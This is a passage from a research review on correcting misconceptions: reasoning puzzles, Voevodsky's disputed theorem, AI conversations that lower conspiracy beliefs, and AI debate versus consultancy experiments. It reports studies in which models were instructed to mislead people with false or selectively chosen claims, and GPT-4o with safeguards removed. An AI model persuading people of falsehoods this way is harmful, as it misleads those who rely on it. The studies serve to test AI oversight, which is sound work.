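Their average confidence in the wrong answer had been 75 out of 100, and about a third had chosen the top rating, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". Confidence didn't predict who would refuse to change. The correct argument was accepted by 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. If the halves were about equal in size, the true acceptance rate among the more confident could plausibly be anywhere from nine points lower to 21 points higher than among the less confident. People who thought they had an especially good reason for the wrong answer were more likely to give it up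 (46% against 30%). The gap was about as large when people saw arguments for both answers (52% against 35%), but that second gap could have been chance, since it came from only 50 people.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument is so simple that some people see it is right before they start thinking of objections. This may explain the contrast with van Loon's pupils, who corrected science misconceptions less often when they were confident in them than when they were unsure. Someone reading about Linda already has all the facts needed to check the argument, whereas a pupil can't verify what a text says about the stars just by thinking about it.

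The harmful reversal rate was zero among the 44 people who had the right answer across the three versions of the Paul and Linda experiment, but with so few people, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. All 44 could also explain their answer, because Trouche and colleagues didn't count people as right if they had given a poor reason. An evaluator who approves a correct analysis out of habit might be easier to talk out of it.

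One control experiment comes closer to that situation. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The right answer is then "we can't tell", because it depends on whether Linda is married, and the argument for "yes" is invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind when they read that argument alongside one for their own answer. So participants weren't just accepting anything that sounded like a careful proof.

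Even so, more than half of the people with a wrong answer kept it after reading a correct argument a few sentences long. Nobody retested the others, so we don't know how long the corrections lasted.

Discussion worked better than a single argument. When 87 Swiss students tried the Paul and Linda puzzle alone, 22% got it right. After they discussed it in small groups, 63% did. All 11 groups with at least one correct member reached the right answer, and in five of them that member had faced a unanimous majority. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* says discussion helps most when people share a goal but disagree about something.

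The students then worked alone on two new puzzles of the same kind, and "we can't tell" really was the right answer to one of them. Of the 55 students who had reached the right answer in their groups, 31 solved both.

### Majorities and experimenters

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used the Paul and Linda puzzle to compare arguments with other reasons for changing one's mind. The table shows the share of people who switched from the usual wrong answer to the right one. The figures come from separate experiments, but all participants came from the same online service.

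| What people read after answering | Corrected |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 other people gave the right answer | 0% |
| The experimenters say this is the right answer | 39% |
| A complete argument from another participant | 50% |
| The experimenters say this is the right answer, with a complete argument | 78% |

Surprisingly, only 39% of people accepted the answer when the experimenters told them it was correct. In the trivia experiments described earlier, people corrected most of their errors after seeing an answer key. But someone who reads that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan can't test that by reasoning. With the puzzle, people probably thought they could see for themselves that the experimenters' answer didn't follow.

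People who accepted the answer on the experimenters' word alone were also less likely to understand it. Seven of these 22 people could give a complete reason for the answer, compared with 25 of 40 when the experimenters had also supplied an argument. Claidière and colleagues never had the experimenters vouch for a wrong answer, so we don't know how many people who were right would have switched to it.

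Telling people how many others agreed made little difference, even alongside arguments. When participants read one argument for each answer, 62% of those who were wrong accepted the right answer if told that most other people had chosen it, compared with 47% if told that most had chosen the wrong one. The difference could be due to chance.

Shortening the argument did more harm. Some participants read only an incomplete version, such as the remark that the answer would be the same whatever Linda's marital status. This persuaded 22% of those who had been wrong, less than half the share that the complete version persuaded. Most of those it persuaded could then write out the whole argument, so they had worked out the missing steps themselves. A critic who leaves out steps to save the evaluator time will therefore persuade fewer people, though those who are persuaded may understand the argument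 just as well.

In one experiment, people who had changed their minds wrote their own arguments for the next participants to read, and after eight rounds the arguments were still about as persuasive as at the start. In another, with groups averaging 19 students, the right answer spread quickly when students could discuss the puzzle but hardly at all when they could only see each other's answers. In one group, nobody had the right answer before the discussion, and the group never found it.

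Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be very committed to their answers to a puzzle, since their careers don't depend on it and accepting the argument doesn't require them to reconsider earlier work. They reply that mathematicians quickly accepted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, even though it contradicted beliefs on which leading figures such as David Hilbert had staked their careers. But the people most committed to a belief may not determine how quickly their field abandons it.

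### When the right answer doesn't explain the wrong one

In an experiment with ten-year-olds, Trouche and colleagues found a puzzle on which good arguments often failed. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made? He has made €20, because he made €10 on each sale. Many people say €10, because they think that buying the stamp back for €80 cancelled his first profit.

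On two other puzzles, the right answer won in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had found it. On the stamp puzzle it won in only 8 of 13, and confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded the others. The children who were right had done the sum correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't explain what was wrong with the other way of thinking, which seems just as reasonable.

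They cite another study in which the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the collector bought and sold two different objects instead of the same one twice. A child who wanted to persuade the group could have asked about two stamps instead of one. This makes it obvious that there are two separate profits, and that buying the same stamp back doesn't cancel the first.

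### Voevodsky's theorem

A similar problem occurred in research mathematics. In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published *∞-Groupoids and Homotopy Types*, a paper on describing shapes with algebra. Voevodsky later won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The paper is in homotopy theory, where mathematicians treat two shapes as equivalent if they differ only by continuous deformations such as stretching and bending. They can describe a shape by listing its points, the paths between them, the ways of sliding one path into another, the ways of sliding those into each other, and so on. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic system that represents all these levels.

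Such systems are hard to work with because the usual rules of algebra hold only loosely. For example, a walk might go from home to a bakery, then to a station, then to work. Suppose that joining two paths means covering both in one hour, with half an hour for each. If you join the first two legs and then add the third, you have a quarter of an hour for each of the first two legs and half an hour for the last. If you join the last two legs first, you have half an hour for the first leg and a quarter of an hour for each of the others. Both walks follow the same route with different timing, so strictly speaking they are different paths, although the timing of one can be gradually adjusted to match the other.

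Calculations would be much simpler if rules like this held exactly. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a system with exact rules for joining paths can still describe every shape, as long as the rule for undoing a path remains loose. (Walking to the bakery and back isn't the same path as standing still at home, but one can shrink it to that.)

In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a preprint, *Homotopy Types of Strict 3-groupoids*, which implied that the theorem was false. He showed that no system with such exact rules can fully describe an ordinary sphere, even at just the first three levels above the points. Exact rules would make the second and third levels of a simple shape like the sphere independent of each other, but in the real sphere they are connected.

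Voevodsky described his reaction in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He remained sure their theorem was right until the autumn of 2013, and he doesn't say in the essay what changed his mind.

He gives two reasons for the delay. One is that Simpson hadn't been able to show where the mistake was in the original paper, so it wasn't clear whether the paper or his counterexample was wrong. Simpson thought the paper was unclear about identities, the paths that stay at one point, and that its argument might prove a different theorem in which the rules for identities were also loose. But he didn't identify a particular step and show that it was false.

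The other reason is that Kapranov and Voevodsky were both well known by 1998. Voevodsky writes that other mathematicians doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but none of them challenged him or Kapranov about it. The counterexample therefore kept others from relying on the theorem, but it did not convince Kapranov and Voevodsky that they had made an error.

Voevodsky reacted very differently to another of his mistakes around the same time. In 1999 and 2000 he gave lectures based on a different paper, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then discovered a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993, but none had noticed the mistake. He accepted that the lemma couldn't be saved, proved a weaker one that was good enough, and published the correction in 2006.

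This time he knew exactly which step was wrong. That probably made the mistake easier to accept, but he had also found it himself and could repair the proof without losing the main results. With the theorem on ∞-groupoids, he would have had to give up the result itself, on the word of someone who might have been mistaken.

A reader of the argument about Linda doesn't have to choose between two lines of reasoning in this way. The argument keeps the premise that we don't know whether she is married and shows that this doesn't matter, so nothing in the original reasoning still supports the wrong answer. Vazsonyi's simulation showed Erdős that his answer was wrong, but not why. Erdős could at least count the wins, whereas Voevodsky had to weigh an abstract counterexample against his own proof, which still looked correct to him.

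It was reasonable for Voevodsky to doubt the counterexample at first, because two arguments with opposite conclusions can't both be right and he knew his own much better. After a while, though, the disagreement should have been a reason to check both papers line by line. He came to think mathematicians should use computers to check their proofs, which would force them to justify every step.

The cases of Erdős and Voevodsky don't show how often experts resist a correct argument. We know about them because they are striking, while mathematicians who quickly accept a counterexample are seldom written about. Voevodsky's case shows that expertise, full access to a correct argument and 15 years to think about it are sometimes not enough to correct a misconception. His explanation, that nobody had located the mistake, is plausible and has some support from the stamp puzzle, but it is his own judgement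 in hindsight. To test it, researchers could give one group of evaluators only the counterexample, and another group the same counterexample along with the step at which the original argument fails.

A critic with a counterexample can often find that step. If a proof claims to cover every shape and the sphere is a counterexample, the critic can substitute the sphere for the general shape and check each line. The first line that is false for the sphere must contain the mistake or rest on an unjustified step just before it. The author may still disagree, but the two are then arguing about one line rather than about which of two long papers to trust.

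## Conspiracy believers in conversation with an AI model

A critic who first finds out why someone holds a belief can answer those reasons directly, which Simpson's counterexample didn't do for Voevodsky. Researchers have recently had an AI model try this with people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists think facts can't dislodge such beliefs because people hold them to satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or control.

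### Eight minutes of argument

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address each believer's own evidence. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who rated their theory 50 or higher.

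The participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model had instructions to talk them out of the theory and received their reasons and rating at the start. For example, someone might cite the flag that seems to wave without wind as evidence that NASA faked the moon landings. The model could reply that a rod held the flag out and that, with no air to slow it, the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts let go. Its replies were often hundreds of words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

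| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after arguing about the theory | 21% | 19% |
| Fall in belief after an unrelated conversation | 1% | 3% |
| Difference, on the 100-point scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

A participant who started at 80 and fell by 21% would end at 63 and still believe the theory. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. This is the closest figure to a correction rate, and it suggests that about one believer in four gave up the theory because of the conversation. The argument about Paul and Linda did better, but it concerned Linda's marital status, which few people care about.

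Ten days and two months later, average belief among participants in the first study was still within a point of where the conversation had left it. Even if the 14% who didn't respond to follow-up had all gone back to their original ratings, the conversation would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points. Confident trivia errors tend to return within a week, as people forget the right answer. Rating a theory doesn't require recalling an answer, so participants may have stayed doubtful even after forgetting why.

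Beliefs that mattered more to people were harder to change. Among those who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The typical fall in this group was nearly 10 points when estimated with a different statistical method. Both figures are below the average for all participants. An evaluator's working principles are probably closer to these important beliefs than to an opinion about the moon landings.

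Arguing about one theory also made people somewhat more sceptical of others. Participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories beforehand, and their belief in the ones they had accepted fell by 9 points, compared with 3 points in the control group. Most of the effect, though, was on the theory they had discussed.

The experiment can't measure a harmful reversal rate because almost all the theories were false. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control, and the model had instructions to argue against these too. Their belief didn't fall on average, but the confidence interval ran from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result is very weak evidence that people resist arguments against true beliefs.

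### Errors in the published data

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described. Costello and his co-authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves.

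They released corrected data on 29 September 2026, as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may have changed slightly.

Independent experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including the three original researchers, extended the result to prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that conversations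 with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, substantially reduced such beliefs among 1,224 Americans who held them.

### Evidence, tailoring and the speaker

The conversations combined several things that might persuade people, including evidence, a friendly tone and attention to each person's reasons. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same researchers with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it only offered information, and when it was brief. Belief did not fall when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

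That last result also makes it less likely that participants in the original study lowered their ratings just to please the researchers. People who got no counterevidence could presumably guess what the researchers wanted just as well, but their ratings didn't change. An analysis of the model's tactics found that only reasoning-based ones accounted for changes in belief, so friendliness probably contributed little.

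The effect of tailoring is harder to isolate. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which compared a conversation with an AI model to a fixed list of facts. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second held conspiratorial views about the event.

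Arguing with the model lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated conversation did in both experiments. It also lowered belief more than the fact list did, by 5.6 points after the attempt on Trump and 6.5 after Kirk's death. The list therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated conversation. Tailoring may not explain all of the model's advantage, because the model could do several other things that a list can't. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed out that an unanswered question isn't evidence of a plot.

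A critique that comes with the output is more like the fact list than the conversation, unless the evaluator has already written down reasons for the critic to answer.

It is less clear whether the conversation would also protect people against the next conspiracy theory. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. Participants who had argued with the model about the first attempt had about half the control groups' odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no detectable effect on participants' beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan.

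Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The label made no detectable difference to how much the conversations reduced belief in conspiracies.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with theories about COVID-19. A model wrote all the messages, but some participants thought they were arguing with a human. Relative to participants who had an unrelated conversation, belief fell by 8 points among those who thought they were arguing with an AI and by 14 points among those who thought it was a human. In these groups, 12% and 18%, respectively, dropped below the midpoint, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers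 excluded 87 people who doubted that the "human" was real. If doubters were also harder to persuade, excluding them could have inflated the effect of the human label, though they had started with similar beliefs.

Participants in that study thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI, which may explain the difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also links persuasion to perceived neutrality. If evaluators think a critic is biased, they may reject even its correct objections.

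Boissin and colleagues also tested claims that experts reject but that don't involve a conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific ones. Belief in these claims fell by only 5 points, half as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. An evaluator's misconceptions are more like these claims than like conspiracy theories, so the 20% figure may be too optimistic for evaluators.

### The backfire effect and the average correction

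Nyhan has concluded that the *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the belief it contradicts, is rare, although research on it has led many people to expect it. In 2010, he and Jason Reifler had reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and didn't find the effect. In the 2024 conversations, belief fell on average in every subgroup that Costello and colleagues examined, though some individuals may have become more convinced.

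A milder worry is that corrections do nothing. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled results from 74 reports with 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science were unsuccessful on average. It also found that detailed corrections worked better than short ones.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, disputed the main conclusion. They quote the average effect as 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. In an earlier version of their critique, they quoted 0.19, based on fewer results. The dispute is about the comparisons that went into this average. Some of the pooled studies compared people who got a correction with people who had seen only the misinformation, while others compared them with people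 who had never seen it.

Suppose 20% of people believe a false claim without having read about it, 70% believe it after reading a misleading article, and 40% believe it after reading both the article and a correction. The correction effect is the 30-point fall from 70% to 40%, and the persistence effect is the 20 points of damage that remain. Averaging the first as a success (+30) and the second as a failure (−20) gives only 5 points in the correction's favour, even though the correction undid more than half of the damage.

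In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended combining the correction and persistence effects as scientifically justified. They also reported a correction effect of 0.39 by itself, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This is the relevant figure for deciding whether to correct someone, and it is clearly above zero. The persistence effect shows that a corrected evaluator may still judge less well than one who never had the misconception.

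The original calculation seems sound, since Hu, Lu and Yang reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*. Simmons (2025) makes the more basic objection in *Meaningless Means #4* that averages of this kind are meaningless, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Even the 0.39 is therefore only a rough guide.

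The conversations with GPT-4 Turbo look much more effective on the same scale, at 1.15 in the first study and 0.79 in the second. Part of the gap arises because Costello and colleagues excluded everyone whose initial rating was below 50, which narrowed the spread of ratings and made the effect look larger. A fall of 17 points out of 100 is still substantial.

Detailed corrections probably help because they are more likely to contain a reason to change one's mind. In *Just the facts*, the model was still effective when it was concise, as long as it presented evidence. A critic should therefore cut repetition before evidence.

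### The same conversation in favour of a false claim

The 2024 experiment was a form of consultancy in which the model nearly always argued for the right answer. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of its conversations as true. The experiment left open what would happen if the model argued for the conspiracy theory instead.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale.

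| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

In every row except the third, the models had permission to lie, and they raised belief about as readily as they lowered it. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, it instead argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

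Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by nearly two-thirds, without making it detectably worse at correcting people. In 15% of conversations it no longer tried to argue for the theory. In the rest, it was less persuasive than without the instruction, but belief in the theory still rose. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them.

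The participants started out unsure, so these figures are neither correction rates nor harmful reversal rates. Someone with a firm and correct belief might be harder to mislead. But the experiments show that the persuasiveness measured in 2024 didn't depend on the model being right.

### An evaluator who can't tell which conversation it is

In the experiments with GPT-4o, honest and misleading conversations both produced shifts of about 12 points. So if a fluent critic who may or may not be honest makes an undecided reviewer 12 points more confident that an analysis is flawed, that shift is almost no evidence that the critic is right.

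A very large shift is slightly better evidence. In the first of the four experiments, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If both kinds of conversation were equally common, about 70% of shifts that large (16 out of 23) would come from the model arguing against the theory. An evaluator who relied on this would still be wrong about three times in ten, and most conversations produce smaller shifts.

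People's impressions of the critic are no better as a test. In the first two experiments, people rated the model promoting the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger than those of the model arguing against it, and they rated both models equally unbiased. Across all four experiments pooled, ratings favoured the model arguing against the theory, so they seem an unreliable guide either way.

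Checking the critic's claims works better, but only if a misleading critic makes false claims that can be checked. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, 23% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. If false claims were spread evenly across conversations, an evaluator who checked five claims would find at least one false one 73% of the time when the model argued for a theory and 21% of the time when it argued against one. When the model had to use accurate arguments, those shares of false claims fell to 6% and 4%, and five checks would find one 26% and 18% of the time. The evaluator then has to work out what the critic left out, which is much harder for someone who doesn't know the subject.

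People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, so more trust would probably raise both the correction rate and the harmful reversal rate, and less trust would probably lower both. Evaluators therefore can't solve the problem by changing how much they trust AI systems. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less in either direction.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. Models instructed to argue for the theory raised that share by at most 9 points, even when they had raised private belief by 20 points or more. An evaluator who has to put their name to a verdict might be similarly cautious, but nobody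 in these experiments had to approve or reject anything.

After the first experiment, the researchers told the people whom the model had misled what had happened, and another copy of the model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, such follow-up conversations also left the effect of honest arguments intact. But an evaluator who consults a second critic has to judge that critic as well, whereas here the second model had instructions to correct false claims, and the researchers had told participants that the first one had misled them.

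## Judges with prior beliefs in AI debates

In the conspiracy theory experiments, each person argued with a single AI model, so no other model could challenge misleading claims. In a debate, each model has an opponent that can point out its errors and omissions. Supporters of debate hope that this makes a true answer easier to defend than a false one, even when the judge knows less than either model. Earlier debate experiments seldom recorded what the judges believed beforehand. Two recent studies did, so we can work out how many judges who started out wrong changed their minds, and how many who started out right were misled.

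### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

In each session, a judge read a factual claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judge marked it true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In consultancy sessions, one copy of the model argued for one answer, which was correct in half of those sessions. In debate sessions, two copies argued for opposite answers. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, which the judges couldn't open. The consultant's instructions put winning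 ahead of complete honesty. A session took about 11 minutes.

The counts in the last two columns below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
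| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy because debate led half as many of them to abandon a right answer. Debate and consultancy corrected errors at almost identical rates, 45% and 46%. A study that measured only correction rates, as most of the classroom studies did, would have found almost no difference between the two procedures.

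Debate's advantage also depended on who was judging. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and about half of that gap was because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptical judges improved with both procedures, and the difference of just under five points between their final scores could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). They may have trusted the consultant less. When it argued for the judge's own wrong answer, 28% of sceptical judges still switched to the right one, compared with 9% of mainstream judges.

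A judge's general views did little to predict whether they would be wrong on a particular claim. Sceptics started only two to four points behind the mainstream judges, partly because Rahman and colleagues had chosen claims on which both answers sounded plausible. For example, a person who rightly believes that masks work can still misjudge the claim about cloth masks. The corrections in the table are therefore mostly cases where a judge changed their verdict on a single claim, and we don't know whether any sceptic changed their general view of vaccines.

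All the judges did consultancy first, which is a weakness of the design. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice by then and were probably harder to mislead in any format. Their accuracy before the debates was about the same as in the consultancy sessions, so they didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may still have responded to arguments differently. Some of the fall in harmful reversals may come from this selection.

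### What a change of mind is worth as evidence

The consultancy sessions provide an estimate of how well a critique's persuasiveness to an evaluator predicts whether it is right, because the consultant argued for true and false answers under the same conditions. In 223 of these sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer.

| | Sessions | Judge changed their answer | Judge kept it |
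|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong, consultant right | 83 | 62 (74.7%) | 21 |
| Judge right, consultant wrong | 140 | 71 (50.7%) | 69 |

A true argument was more persuasive than a false one, by a factor of 74.7 ÷ 50.7, or about 1.5. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio, and it shows how far a change of mind should shift the odds:

odds that the consultant is right, given that it convinced the judge = odds beforehand × 1.5.

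If the consultant is as likely to be right as wrong, the odds that it is right rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1 when it convinces the judge, which is a rise in probability from 50% to 60%. Suppose an evaluator's verdicts are right 80% of the time and a critic of this kind objects to all of them. Each objection then has a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If an objection convinces her, that chance rises only to 27%, so she should usually keep her first verdict even though she no longer believes it.

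If a critic's objections are right less than about 40% of the time, an evaluator who accepts the ones that convince her will lose more right verdicts than she gains. In this experiment, the judge was initially wrong in 37% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed. The judge made 71 harmful reversals and 62 corrections, and accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

When an objection fails to convince a judge, that is also some evidence that the objection is wrong. Judges kept their answer 25% of the time when it was wrong and 49% of the time when it was right, so the odds that an objection is right fall by about half if the judge keeps their answer. Of the 90 judges who kept their answer, 69 were right.

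If we treat the sessions as independent, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8, and the true uncertainty is larger because each judge did several sessions. The ratio was about 1.3 for mainstream judges and 1.8 for sceptical ones. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but 60% of the judges whom the consultant contradicted gave in.

There are several reasons to expect a ratio above one. Rahman and colleagues found plenty of reliable web pages to support the true answers but had to search for misleading ones, so a consultant arguing for the truth had better material. Models may also argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. Yet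 in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against the model's beliefs got higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. An evaluator who takes a clear argument for a sincere one could therefore be mistaken.

The ratio was so low because the judges couldn't check the sources and consultants on both sides used much the same tactics. Whether right or wrong, consultants most often cited conflicting evidence. Readers of the puzzle about Paul and Linda, by contrast, had everything they needed to test an argument. The ratio for that puzzle would be more than five even at the highest plausible rate of harmful reversals, about 7%.

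A more persuasive consultant doesn't necessarily raise the ratio. In *Confirmation bias*, a study of how evaluators defer to AI systems, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. As the share of people who change their minds approaches 100% on both sides, the ratio approaches one, at which point a change of mind is no evidence of who is right.

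Adding an opposing model made judges less likely to be misled, but also less likely to accept a correct argument. Judges who started out wrong gave up their error 75% of the time when they heard only the case for the truth, compared with 45% when a second model defended the error. Judges who started out right switched to the false answer 51% of the time when they heard only the case for it, compared with 15% when a second model argued for the truth. Wrong judges were thus about three times as likely to be corrected as right judges were to be misled in debate, compared with about 1.5 times with a lone consultant, although the selection of judges may account for some of the improvement.

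### Judges who were sure

Rahman and colleagues also divided the sessions by how confident the judge was at the start. The counts again follow from the published percentages.

| Confidence at the start | Debate: corrected | Debate: reversed | Consultancy: corrected | Consultancy: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 40%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
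| Moderate (40 to 70%) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 33 of 71 (46.5%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |
| Strong (70 to 100%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 31 of 74 (41.9%) | 43 of 161 (26.7%) |

The more confident the judges were in a wrong answer, the less often a debate corrected it. This matches van Loon's results on science misconceptions but is the opposite of the pattern in the trivia experiments. As in van Loon's experiment, nobody with an answer key told the judges they were wrong.

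Nearly all the benefit of debate went to judges who weren't sure to begin with. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among judges with low confidence and 11 among those with moderate confidence, but by less than one point among confident judges. In 229 sessions with confident judges, debate corrected 23 wrong answers and reversed 21 right ones.

Consultancy corrected 41.9% of judges' confident errors, while debate corrected 33.3%. That difference could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if an opponent gives a confident judge reasons to reject the truth. Confident judges in consultancy also abandoned 26.7% of their correct answers, twice the rate in debate, and ended up less accurate than when they started.

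Confidence deserves some weight, since the confident judges in the debate sessions had been right 70% of the time at the start and the others only 56%. But judges were overconfident, and consultancy, in which they talked to a single consultant, made this worse. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which left their confidence less informative than if they had always said 50%.

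### Technologies that few people know about

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose subjects less familiar than COVID-19, about which most people had firm opinions. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes.

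Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, each consistent with one of the general statements. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable.

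In the main debate experiment, participants read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In the first round, one pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other, which hadn't yet seen that argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This is a good argument for a reader who starts with the belief that supersonic airliners were never built, because it uses that false belief as a premise.

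| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
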